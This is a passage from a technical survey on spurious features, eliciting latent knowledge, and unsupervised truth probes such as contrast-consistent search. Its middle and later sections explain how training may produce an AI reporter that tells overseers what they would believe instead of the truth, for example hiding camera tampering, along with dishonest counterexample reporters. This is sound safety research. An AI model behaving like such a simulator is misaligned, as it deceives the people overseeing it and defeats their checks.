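D-BAT maximizes disagreement between predictors, so it suits unlabelled data in which the features always conflict, while DivDis minimizes mutual information and suits data in which the features are unrelated. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proves this for a simple two-dimensional task and a sequential version of DivDis. On the digit-and-vehicle pictures, accuracy fell by as much as 30 points when the mix of agreeing and conflicting cases in the unlabelled data moved away from the one that best suits the method. An engineer can't determine this mix from the unlabelled data alone, but could estimate it by labelling a small random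 sample.

Later methods relax these requirements. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, look for predictors that differ on only some of the unlabelled inputs. This is more realistic when most pictures in the new setting still show cows on grass. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) does not need the separate unlabelled dataset. In an exact tie, however, none of the original training examples separate the two features.

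Models trained to disagree can also disagree too often. *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025) reports that three such models, trained on digits with a perfect colour correlation, became fully confident and disagreed on almost all test images. Their disagreements then no longer pick out the unusual cases. The effect was weaker with five models.

### How many labels a choice needs

Suppose $k$ predictors fit the training data, one of them is right on every example, and the new labels are always correct. If half the candidates answer 0 on an example and half answer 1, labelling it eliminates half of them. After $n$ such labels, $k/2^n$ candidates remain, so the engineer needs $\log_2 k$ labels to find the correct one. That is ten labels for 1,024 candidates and about 20 for a million. No strategy can guarantee success with fewer, because $n$ two-way labels have only $2^n$ possible outcomes.

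Real examples rarely split the candidates evenly, and labellers make mistakes. The next table shows the cost for 1,024 candidates.

| Split of candidates | Wrong labels | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | None | 10 |
| 90–10 | None | About 21 on average, 66 at worst |
| One against the rest | None | Up to 1,023 |
| 50–50 | 10% | At least about 19 on average, for near certainty |
| 50–50, each example labelled seven times | 10% | 70, for a 97% chance of success |

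When the candidates split 90–10 on a case, its label usually agrees with the majority and eliminates only a tenth of them. Such a label provides 0.47 bits of information on average, compared with one bit when the split is even. If 10% of labels are wrong, a label for an evenly split case provides only 0.53 bits. At that error rate, an engineer who uses just ten labels and ignores the errors has only a 35% chance that all ten are right.

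Taking the majority of seven labels helps if the errors are independent, as when different people make occasional slips, but not if everyone makes the same mistake. The new labels must also follow the standard the predictor is meant to meet. In the main coloured-digit example, more labels from the original process would favour colour and so eliminate the shape predictor.

Labelling examples at random is much less efficient than labelling disputed ones. Lee and colleagues prove that

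$$m = \frac{2\ln(2N/\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

random labels are enough to pick the best of $N$ heads with probability at least $1 - \delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in error rate between the best two. If two heads disagree on 5% of examples and one of them is always right, $\Delta$ is 0.05, and the formula asks for about 3,500 labels for 95% confidence. That is very cautious, because 59 random labels already give a 95% chance of including a disputed example. Labelling a disputed example directly takes one.

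The candidate predictors are usually harder to obtain than the labels, because the methods typically train two to five predictors. Collin Burns has proposed a similar process of elimination for language models, starting from a short list of internal features that behave like truth.

*Active learning* usually means labelling the examples the current model is least certain about, but this can miss examples where colour and shape conflict, because a model that follows colour can be confidently wrong about them. In *Active Learning of Robust Models*, Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026) instead average the model's uncertainty over all the examples from each source, such as a camera or hospital, and label examples from the source with the highest average. They tested this on 4,000 coloured digits from four sources, one of which had the opposite colour correlation and supplied 10% of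 the images, and on tissue images from five hospitals.

| Way of choosing examples | Labels for 70% worst-group accuracy, coloured digits | Labels for 90% accuracy at the worst hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain source | 106 | 66 |
| Equal numbers from each source | 360 | 464 |
| Most uncertain examples | 736 | 370 |
| At random | Not reached | Not reached |

The advantage shrank when each source contained a mixture of both correlations, because the name of the source then revealed less about its images.

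### Randomized and edited examples

An engineer who already suspects a particular feature can create the missing variation. They can randomize the feature, as with the coin toss for ink colour, or edit existing examples, for instance by recolouring a digit or deleting the ward from a patient's record while leaving everything else unchanged.

Randomization gives strong evidence from few images if the engineer treats the randomized images as a separate environment. In the shape-first chain, a red image has label 1 with probability 0.9 in the original data and 0.5 in the randomized data. With 100 red images from each, this gap is about seven standard errors, so an invariance test would reject colour. Ordinary training on the pooled data would need far more randomized images. If a share $s$ of all the images has random colours, colour agrees with the label in $0.9 - 0.4s$ of them, and shape still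 agrees in 0.75. The most accurate rule therefore predicts the label that colour indicates until $s$ exceeds 37.5%.

Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023) varied this share in a controlled study, *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*. Their networks had to predict a variable A from points whose position depended on both A and a second variable, B. Because A influenced B, a network could use signs of B as a shortcut. In the interventional examples, they set B independently of A, and they measured reliance on the shortcut by how far accuracy fell on these examples.

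| Task | Effect of more interventional data | Effect of a larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: a straight line separates the values of A | 1% was enough to prevent any drop | Not the limiting factor |
| Hard: the boundary for A is more complex than that for B | Reliance on B fell | Reliance on B fell |
| Impossible: the values of A overlap, so no rule is perfect | Reliance on B fell | Reliance on B rose, especially with little interventional data |

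The 1% result came from a training method that kept interventional examples in separate batches. When the batches were mixed, ordinary training stayed robust until the interventional share fell to about 1%. The noisy coloured digits resemble the impossible task because shape predicts their label only 75% of the time. There is therefore little reason to expect a 1% share of interventional examples to be enough for them.

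An edited example can keep its old label or get a new one. If every digit appears once in red and once in green with the same label, colour no longer predicts the label. But keeping the old label assumes that colour is irrelevant, which is the point in dispute. In the colour-first chain, recolouring a digit should change its label. Asking a person to label the edited image, as Deng and Jia propose for altered examples, avoids this assumption.

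Editing also requires someone to name the suspect feature, whereas rival predictors can reveal one nobody had considered. *UNMASK* (2026) automates part of this work for text classifiers. A language model reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns that recur but are not logically necessary for the task. Each proposal comes with a true-or-false test that a computer can run on any text. A second language model then edits texts to check whether the classifier relies on the pattern. Patterns that the first model doesn't propose remain untested.

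### Ways the procedure can fail

Rival predictors don't help if the unlabelled data contain the same correlation. For example, more records from hospitals that all isolate their measles patients would not separate the rash from the ward. Benoit and colleagues found that DivDis and D-BAT fall to chance performance as the correlation in the unlabelled data becomes complete. Editing a record could still separate the two features, provided someone could give the right diagnosis for the edited version.

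The intended predictor may also be missing from the list. Lee and colleagues tested this with pictures made of four parts, each of which was enough to determine the label. With four heads, the best head for each part scored as follows.

| Part of the picture | Best head (%) | Best achievable (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.4 | 99.7 |
| House number | 75.1 | 89.7 |
| Clothing | 66.1 | 77.4 |
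| Photograph of an object | 53.4 | 68.7 |

An engineer who wanted to classify the photographs would have no useful candidate, and could only use labels to find the least bad one. This failure is easy to overlook with two candidates and two possible answers, because one candidate or the other is right in each disputed case. If the better candidate is right in only 60% of those cases, the intended predictor is probably missing. Labelling some examples on which the candidates agree can also reveal mistakes they share.

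Training more rivals doesn't reliably help. When Benoit and colleagues increased the number from two to five on the bird pictures, the best D-BAT model still scored 57.1% on the worst group. The choice of network mattered more, and the best network scored 10 to 20 points higher than the second-best. In another experiment with D-BAT, a simple network scored 89.2% and a more complex one 56.7%, but with different unlabelled data the simple network scored 55.4% and the complex one 77.0%.

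Predictors can also disagree for reasons unrelated to the tied features. If the unlabelled pictures come from a new camera, a rival can predict from colour on pictures from the old camera and give the opposite of the colour-based answer on pictures from the new one. This is a practical version of Goodman's "grue". Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when telling the labelled and unlabelled pictures apart is easier than learning another feature. Large networks learn such shortcuts more easily, which is one reason the weight $\alpha$ had to range from 1 to one millionth.

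Diversity alone therefore guarantees very little. Benoit and colleagues prove that, for any 1,000 unlabelled examples with two possible labels, there are 1,999 predictors such that any two agree on at most half of the examples and none does better than guessing. DivDis and D-BAT still rely on the network's preference for ordinary features to produce the candidate predictors, although the final choice among them is based on labels.

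Labelling the disputed cases requires someone who can find out the right answer. A laboratory test can settle whether a patient with a rash has measles, but this may be impossible for an old record with no test result. A doctor who guesses from the ward would supply labels that favour the ward predictor, and a second doctor with the same habit would only add false confidence. The same problem arises when one predictor tracks the truth and the other tracks what people believe. Where people are mistaken, their labels favour the wrong predictor, unless someone can establish the answers independently of those beliefs.

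## Truth and human belief when every training label is correct

Engineers could try to keep mistaken beliefs out of the labels by training a model only on questions that people can answer reliably. Even if every label is then correct, the model may learn to report what people would believe instead of what is true. These answers differ only on questions that people would get wrong, and the training data contain none.

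### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery using a *predictor*. This network takes the start of a video from the vault's camera and a proposed series of actions, and predicts how the video will continue. The system chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

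Some of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a fake image of it. To predict that image, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations, even though the screen doesn't show it. This information is the system's *latent knowledge*, and eliciting it means training the system to report it when asked.

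The obvious method is to add a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People label cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, including some clumsy attempts at tampering. The engineers train the reporter on these labels and hope it will also answer correctly in harder cases.

At least two different reporters would do well in this training. An *honest reporter* translates the predictor's state into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the honest reporter finds the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. An *evaluation simulator* takes only the actions and the predicted video from the predictor, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude. Christiano and colleagues call these the "direct translator" and the "human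 simulator". The table shows how each would answer the question about the diamond.

| Situation | Label | Honest reporter | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe, camera working | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond stolen in plain view | No | No | No |
| Diamond stolen, clumsy tampering | No | No | No |
| Diamond stolen, undetectable tampering | None | No | Yes |

The reporter that says what is true and the reporter that says what a person would believe give the same answer on every labelled example, so they have the same loss on any amount of training data. A labelled picture of a cow on sand can separate the animal from its usual background, but separating these two reporters requires an example of undetectable tampering, which nobody can label by watching the video.

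Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* makes the same point about language models. Removing every mistake from the training answers does not make training favour the truth over what the questioner thinks is true.

### Truthfulness and honesty

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They describe the world with a *causal influence diagram*, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. The graph has nodes for ordinary variables, for the agent's decision (here, its answer), and for the reward the agent receives in training. Arrows into the decision show what the agent can observe.

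An answer $y$ to a question about a variable $Y$ is *truthful* if $Y = y$. It is *honest* if the agent's own model of the world gives no other value a higher probability:

$$P_A(y \mid o) = \max_{y'} P_A(y' \mid o).$$

Here $o$ is everything the agent observes when it answers, $P_A(y \mid o)$ is the probability that its model then gives to $Y = y$, and $y'$ ranges over the possible values of $Y$. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who relies on linesmen to judge whether a player is offside. The linesmen are right 99% of the time. A referee who repeats one of their mistakes, or who overrules a correct report in the mistaken belief that they have taken bribes, is honest but not truthful.

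Truthfulness and honesty coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations determine the answer. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, such an agent's best guesses are always correct. Rewarding true answers also encourages honesty in agents that know less. For example, if an infallible video review checked every call, a referee would do best to report whatever seemed most likely.

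Economists have long used rules of this kind to draw out private information. For instance, in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the best strategy is to bid what the object is worth to you. This works because the winner receives the object. But a model in everyday use gets no reward for an honest answer, so its honesty has to carry over from training to situations where nobody checks.

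### Two objectives that reward the same answers

In another of Friedl and colleagues' examples, developers train a model to classify code as correct or incorrect, using a human engineer's verdicts as labels. The engineer is always right about the training code. Later, people use the model on code with subtle faults that the engineer would miss.

One possible objective rewards the model for giving the correct answer, and another rewards it for giving the engineer's verdict. Friedl and colleagues call a training environment *ambiguous* between two objectives if the same policies are optimal for both in every training distribution. The code-review task is ambiguous because each training distribution corresponds to an available environment, and the engineer's verdict is correct in every available environment.

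The problem is worse if the evaluator makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict. A mistake is *learnable* if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every agent that earns the highest possible reward is an evaluation simulator.

Suppose the engineer overlooks a certain kind of timing fault 70% of the time. A model that recognizes the fault earns a reward 70% of the time by answering "correct" and 30% by answering "incorrect", so the dishonest answer earns more on average. If the engineer overlooked the fault only 10% of the time, "incorrect" would earn a reward 90% of the time, and the honest answer would earn more. The theorem therefore does not cover occasional random slips.

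It also assumes that the best answer depends on the circumstances and that the answer affects nothing except the reward. Both assumptions are reasonable for a code reviewer. It is less realistic to assume that the network earns the highest possible reward, because a real network may never learn to recognize a rare type of mistake.

Training can still produce an honest reporter when the labels contain a few learnable mistakes, if something else about training favours honesty. If a million labels included ten such mistakes, recording which ten would take about 180 bits. The description-length measure of Marty and colleagues would therefore still favour the honest reporter if its rule were more than about 180 bits shorter than the simulator's. Christiano and colleagues make the same point without numbers. They also suggest penalizing an answer only when a person is confident that another answer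 is better, and using an AI critic to point out how the person might be wrong. They therefore concentrate on the case where the labels contain no mistakes.

Friedl and colleagues' main theorem covers that case. It has four premises:

- The reward depends on whether the answer matches the evaluator's best guess. Developers cannot reward the truth directly when they have no way to observe it.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes in any training distribution.
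- The evaluator does make mistakes in at least one other distribution, such as code with subtle faults.
- Training is *indifferent* between agents that are fully capable in the training distributions. This means that, for all the developers know, it may produce any of them.

The conclusion is that training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof uses an agent that understands the world accurately but always gives the verdict the engineer would give. During training this verdict is always correct, so the agent earns full reward, and by the last premise training may produce it. When the code has a subtle fault that the engineer would miss, the agent says the code is correct, although its own model of the world implies otherwise.

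### How much the theorem proves

The theorem shows that a simulator is possible, but not how likely it is. Because Friedl and colleagues define indifference by what the developers know, a training method that always produced honest models would count as indifferent if nobody could tell this in advance. Most of the result also comes from the premise of indifference. Once training is assumed to be able to produce any agent that earns full reward, the proof only has to show that a simulator is one of them.

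In their abstract, Friedl and colleagues claim more broadly that no feedback-based training that depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. The theorem supports this only where such training doesn't favour any of the rules that fit the labels equally well, and real training usually does. The pictures that paired a digit with a vehicle showed that gradient descent can consistently favour one of two such rules.

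The premise that the evaluator makes mistakes somewhere is hard to dispute when the evaluator is human. Two of the paper's simplifications make the problem easier than it would be in practice. It assumes that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, and that the evaluator has an accurate model of the world, which Friedl and colleagues call overly optimistic.

The dispute is therefore about which reporter real training favours. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that training would favour honesty, since the predictor has already inferred what is happening and the reporter only has to translate. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another hopeful view, common among machine-learning researchers, that a model that learns to be honest early will stay honest because small updates are enough to preserve honesty and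 switching to dishonesty would take a larger one. Neither view guarantees an honest reporter, so researchers have looked for ways to make training favour one.

### Penalties meant to favour honesty

The usual tool is a *regularizer*, a penalty added to the loss that depends on the reporter's structure or calculations as well as its answers. When two reporters answer every training question correctly, training favors the one with the lower penalty. Christiano and colleagues tested such penalties on paper. One person proposes a training method, and another tries to describe a possible world in which it would produce a dishonest reporter. They reject the method if they find even one such world.

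A penalty on complexity may favor an honest reporter over a simulator, because the reporter only has to translate a few concepts while the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the translation becomes more complex as the predictor's model of the world differs more from ours.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. Their imaginary predictor tracks every cell, while people see only rough counts and think in terms of moving objects. An honest reporter must store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object, and the length of that description grows in proportion to the object's size. The rules people use to describe how objects behave grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, imitating people is simpler than reporting honestly.

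A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness. An honest reporter can reuse what the predictor has already computed, whereas a simulator must go through the human reasoning itself. But if that reasoning is quick to imitate, the time needed stays fixed as the predictor grows, while translating from a predictor with $10^{13}$ variables may require examining a large share of them. Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about this penalty, because it might be possible to find training questions on which imitation is slow and translation is fast.

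They also considered penalizing reporters for using results that the predictor calculates late. This would penalize a reporter that simulates what people will believe, because it needs the predicted video, which the predictor calculates last. However, the predictor can sometimes determine what people will believe before it determines what is true. For example, a robber might first tamper with the camera so that it always shows the diamond, then steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the predictor has calculated the tampering, it can determine that people will think the diamond is safe, but not yet whether it is. A reporter that answers "safe" at that point gets a lower penalty than one that uses the later result about whether the diamond is actually safe.

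In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas. It received 197 proposals and gave out $274,000. A common suggestion was to reward reporters whose answers depend strongly on the predictor's internal state. For example, a state in which the diamond is safe and a state in which it has been stolen can lead to the same video. An honest reporter answers differently in the two cases, which a simple simulator cannot do.

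The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a *random seed*, a number a computer uses to generate apparently random choices. This reporter works out which situations a person would consider possible after seeing the video, and uses the seed to pick one. If a person would put the chance of tampering at 1%, it reports tampering in about 1% of such cases, but these are unrelated to the cases where tampering occurred. Its answers change with the predictor's state, so it earns the reward. It also matches the training labels, because people are certain about those cases and so there is only one answer to pick.

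The next table gives four more proposals from the original report and the prize round.

| Proposal | Why it might favour honesty | How a dishonest reporter could succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Penalize reporters that work with many different predictors | A simulator needs only the video, but a translation fits one predictor | It checks for the expected predictor and gives nonsense answers with any other |
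| Reward answers that help a second AI system, for example to guess the predictor's state | True answers contain information about that state | It hides the information in details that nobody can check, such as events on the dark side of the Moon |
| Require similar answers for similar internal states | Human belief can change abruptly, as when a fake screen goes up just too fast for the camera to record | Similar states may describe very different situations, like two sentences that differ by the word "not" |
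| Train reporters for a series of gradually better predictors | Each small update should preserve honesty | A predictor starts to represent the world in a new way, and imitation is easier to add than a new translation |

*ELK Proposal* describes a different approach, in which the predictor must do part of its computation inside a fixed imitation of a human mind. The hope is that this imitation will be useful to the predictor only if it is given an honest description of the situation. But the predictor could instead give it the views from imaginary extra cameras. These views would be informative in training but misleading whenever the tampering would fool the extra cameras too.

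Checking answers across many cases may be more promising. Suppose some plans repeatedly access one part of the computer's memory, and people see no significance in this. The predictor gives these plans a 49% chance of successful tampering and a 1% chance of really stopping the thief, while people would put both at 1%. The diamond then looks safe in about half of the predicted videos. A simulator has to explain each of these safe-looking videos as a person would, so it reports tampering in about half of them and a successful defence in the other half, but almost never both. An honest reporter's answers would show that the two events are independent. Developers could penalize the simulator's suspicious pattern.

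A more elaborate simulator might adjust its answers to hide the pattern. It would need information about where the human model goes wrong, but might get this from a model much smaller than the predictor. Christiano and colleagues say that this argument is far from conclusive, and that some consistency check may give honest reporters a large advantage.

These counterexamples all describe possible worlds without estimating how common such worlds are. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* explicitly claims only that the failures are possible. The counterexamples depend on particular conditions, which the Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* lists. For example, the predictor must be vastly larger than the human model and yet have a shorter description, as a detailed simulation based on simple physical laws might. A new method has to work when all the conditions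 hold at once, unless its proposer can show that some of them conflict. A real network might meet only a few of them, so a penalty that fails in the worst case could still work on it.

Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest combining methods in practice by training several reporters with different penalties and data, and rejecting a plan if any of them reports tampering. A dishonest reporter would most likely report no tampering, so a report of tampering deserves attention even if only a minority of reporters give it. They warn that this reasoning fails if training rewards the reporters for being different, because that reward could itself lead one of them to report tampering. Methods such as DivDis and D-BAT reward such differences and rely on new labels to choose between the results.

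### The best evaluator's verdict

Better labels can rule out some simulators. Christiano and colleagues consider asking one person to tamper with the vault in a way that would fool another. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the software. The tamperer exploits one of them, while an observer checks three others and finds nothing wrong. If the tamperer supplies the label, a reporter that imitates the observer gets the case wrong. A reporter that imitates someone who checks all 100 weaknesses gets it right, even though it would miss an attack based on physics that nobody understands.

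Other ways of improving the labels have the same problem. Developers might give the labellers extra cameras whose readings the predictor was never trained to predict. As the Alignment Research Center points out, a simulator could predict those readings too and work out what a person who had them all would conclude. If AI assistants help people understand more, a simulator can imitate people with assistants. If developers train on the judgements of a series of increasingly careful evaluators, the model may learn to imitate an even more careful one, who can still be fooled.

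These cases suggest a general limit on what labelled environments can reveal. A label exists only if someone or something could settle the question, whether by an expert's judgement, a laboratory test or an inspection after the event. Let $B$ be the verdict of the best evaluator available for each question, using all the evidence that the developers could collect, and let $T$ be the true answer. If every label $Y$ is correct, then

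$$P_e(Y = 1 \mid T = 1) = P_e(Y = 1 \mid B = 1) = 1$$

in every labelled environment $e$, and both probabilities are 0 when $T$ and $B$ are 0. Both features pass any invariance test, and they take the same value on every labelled example. To separate them, developers would need a correct label for a question that their best evaluator gets wrong, and they have no way to obtain one. This conclusion is an inference from the arguments above. Neither Christiano and colleagues nor Friedl and colleagues state it in terms of environments.

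The limit applies only to the best evaluator. Labels from a specialist can still separate the truth from what a novice would believe, so varying how much the evaluators know can help. Being unable to separate the truth from the best evaluator's beliefs is also harmless where that evaluator is never wrong. For example, running a test settles whether a program passes it, so a model that predicts the result also predicts the truth.

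Truth and the best evaluator's belief also agree in simulated worlds, because the best evaluator of a simulation is someone who can read the true answer from the computer's records, even if no camera in the simulation could reveal it. The Alignment Research Center doubts that developers could build enough realistic simulations, and warns that a reporter that is honest about simulations might not be honest about the real world.

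The best evaluator's verdict could also be complicated to imitate, since it may combine many experts, instruments and later inspections. A preference for simple or fast reporters might then favour the truth, but the training method would have to supply that preference. For similar reasons, the Alignment Research Center suspects that better data alone cannot solve the problem, and that the loss will probably have to depend on a model's internal structure. Other researchers have searched trained models' activations for truth without using labels.

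## Searching a language model for truth without labels

If nobody can label the questions on which truth and human belief differ, engineers could try to search for truth without labels. A statement and its negation cannot both be true, and engineers can check whether a model's internal features respect this rule without knowing which of the two is true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) based *contrast-consistent search* (CCS) on this idea in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*.

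### Contrast-consistent search

The method takes a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and answers it both ways. This gives a *contrast pair* of texts, $x^+$ ending in "Yes" and $x^-$ ending in "No". The researchers run the language model on both texts and record its activations for each. From the activations for each "Yes" text, they subtract the average over all the "Yes" texts, and they do the same for the "No" texts. Without this step, the most obvious difference between the two sets of activations would be the one caused by the last word.

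A probe turns the adjusted activations $\tilde\phi(x)$ into a number between 0 and 1:

$$p(x) = \sigma\big(\theta^{\top}\tilde\phi(x) + b\big).$$

Here $\theta$ and $b$ are the quantities the probe learns, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The output should be the probability that the text is true. Training minimizes the average, over all the questions, of

$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

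The loss has two terms, neither of which uses the right answer. The first, the *consistency loss*, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the second, the *confidence loss*, penalizes the probe unless one of the two probabilities is near zero.

The loss also does not determine which answers mean "true", because reversing all of them gives the same consistency and confidence. In their tests, Burns and colleagues reported whichever of the two interpretations was more accurate. That choice uses labels, although they describe a way to choose without labels in principle.

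Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on labels gave 83.7%. In another test, the prompt began with several wrongly answered questions, which can lead a model to give more wrong answers. The direct accuracy of the model UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This fits the hope that the probe detects something other than the model's upcoming answer. But the misleading prompts had little effect on most of the other models, so the evidence comes mainly from UnifiedQA.

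Burns and colleagues expected the method to find truth because they thought few other features in a language model would have the same logical consistency.

### Any yes-or-no feature can pass

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that the loss cannot single out truth. Let $h$ be any feature that assigns 0 or 1 to each question $q$, and consider a probe with $p(x^+) = h(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$. Its consistency loss is

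$$\big[h(q) - (1 - (1 - h(q)))\big]^2 = 0,$$

and its confidence loss is $\min\{h(q),\, 1 - h(q)\}^2 = 0$, because one of the two numbers is always 0. No probe can have a lower loss.

Suppose the prompt for the question about cats mentions that a character named Alice thinks cats are not mammals. The table shows the losses of several possible probes on this question.

| What the probe reports | $p(x^+)$, "Yes" | $p(x^-)$, "No" | Consistency loss | Confidence loss |
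|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice's opinion | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The truth, with 80% confidence | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 for every text | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 for every text | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A probe that tracks Alice's opinion has the same loss as one that tracks the truth. It even has a lower loss than a probe that is 80% sure of the right answer, because the confidence loss penalizes all doubt, including justified doubt.

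A second theorem covers probes that give intermediate probabilities, using a corrected confidence loss that treats outputs near 0 and near 1 alike. For any probe and any pattern of yes-or-no answers (100 questions have $2^{100}$ such patterns), another probe follows the pattern and has the same loss. To construct it, both of the original probe's probabilities are replaced with one minus their value wherever its answer differs from the pattern. For example, 0.8 and 0.3 become 0.2 and 0.7, so their sum changes from 1.1 to 0.9, which is equally far from 1.

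These theorems show that the misleading probes exist, but not that training finds them. A probe of the kind used in CCS can detect only what the language model already represents in a suitable form. Farquhar and colleagues note that the prompt, the model and the training procedure may all affect which feature the probe learns, and that none of these gives a principled reason to expect that feature to be truth.

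### Random words and a character's opinions

They therefore tested the method on three language models: Chinchilla-70B, T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5 further trained to follow instructions. They compared CCS with two standard methods that look for structure in the differences between the paired activations. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the data vary most, and k-means sorts the data into clusters. They ran each method from 50 random starting points.

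In the first experiment, the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. With Chinchilla, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. PCA and k-means identified the added word instead, as did many of the CCS runs, with 100% accuracy. The effect was less consistent elsewhere. PCA and k-means still did well at identifying a text's topic, and T5-FLAN-XXL was more resistant to the added words.

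The second experiment replaced the random words with an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and after each review it stated whether she thought the review was positive or negative. The methods learned to predict her opinion and ignored the review. With T5-FLAN-XXL, the result was similarly clear only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times.

The researchers chose Alice's opinion at random, so it matched the correct answer only half the time. A learner with even a few dozen labels would have discarded it. This failure differs from that of the coloured digits, where colour's link to the label never varied, because Alice's opinion had no link to the label. The wrong feature succeeded because the consistency test accepts many features.

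Both failures occur because other features also satisfy the condition that researchers use to identify the intended one. Among the features that satisfy it, invariant risk minimization favours the one that predicts best in the available data, while CCS tends to find the one most prominent in the activations. More data of the same kind would not fix either failure.

Both texts in a pair contain the same sentence about Alice, so a probe must combine that sentence with the final word to tell the texts apart. Farquhar and colleagues are careful not to claim that the probe had learned to represent Alice's opinion, because it might only detect whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appears in both places.

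The third experiment removed this explicit clue. The task was to choose the topic of a text, such as a company, an album or an animal. In the prompt's examples, Alice answered correctly unless the topic was a company, in which case she gave a wrong answer because she disliked capitalism. She gave no opinion about the final text, which was about a company in half of the prompts. With Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS runs gave Alice's wrong answer for companies but were fairly accurate on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic. T5-FLAN-XXL remained accurate, but the probes for T5-11B mainly learned whether a text was about a company.

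Of the three experiments, this one is closest to the problem of distinguishing truth from human belief, because Alice is right about everything except one kind of question. Labels for the other topics would fit her answers and the truth equally well. The researchers could tell her answers from the truth because they knew which texts were about companies.

Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and PCA gave similar answers, and took this as a sign that the consistency condition contributes little. EleutherAI, a research group, points out that PCA rewards consistency indirectly. If $A$ and $B$ are the scores of the two texts in a pair, then

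$$\mathrm{Var}(A - B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, B).$$

The difference between the two scores varies most when one tends to be high while the other is low, as should be the case for a statement and its negation. The similarity between the two methods is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

EleutherAI tried to improve the method by requiring paraphrases of a statement to get similar scores and by adding some labelled examples, but had little success. Its team tested the probes on models that answer truthfully when the prompt mentions "Alice" and make systematic errors when it mentions "Bob". They measured *AUROC*, the probability that a probe ranks a random true case above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over all layers, the best version scored 0.648, compared with 0.63 for a simple probe trained on labels and 0.611 for the PCA method.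 The explicit consistency term made the results worse.

### How many features resemble truth

Collin Burns had already considered in 2022 that CCS might find the wrong feature. Burns calls a feature *truth-like* if it has the logical consistency expected of truth. A very capable language model would probably have at least two, one for what it believes and one for what people would say. The first is what an honest reporter would use, and the second is what an evaluation simulator would use. Burns argued that researchers could still find the right one, for four reasons:

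1. The model would consistently represent only a few truth-like features. It's often useful to track whether a statement is true and whether people would think so, but rarely whether Bill Gates would think so, unless the prompt asks.
2. A method like CCS could list these features. After finding one, it could search for another that also has a low loss but is not correlated with the first, and so on.
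3. The model's own belief would be on the list. Burns usually imagined that choosing it would take one to three bits of information, and thought that even ten bits, enough to choose among 1,024 candidates, would not be very different.
4. Those last bits need not come from human labels. On questions beyond human knowledge, the feature for human belief should give an answer near 50–50, while the model's own belief should be confident.

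People are sometimes confident when they lack knowledge, which seems to count against the fourth step. They would be confident and wrong about the diamond with undetectable tampering, for example. But Burns's test has to identify the human feature only once, and it can do that with questions people admit they don't know the answer to. The confidence loss would then help, since a 50–50 answer adds 0.25 to it. The test is less useful against a persona that is confident about everything, such as an astrologer or a political extremist.

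Burns also discussed a third feature, which would represent what a misaligned AI would say. Such a system might lie confidently, so uncertainty would not reveal its lies. In a rough sketch, Burns suggested that the system would have to keep track of its lies, which might make them easier to predict from its representations than from those of an honest system.

Farquhar and colleagues reject the first step. A model can better predict text from the internet if it represents the beliefs of political groups, cultures, famous people and followers of various superstitions, so the list of truth-like features could be very long. They also doubt that stricter consistency tests would shorten the list, because each group's or person's beliefs are largely consistent.

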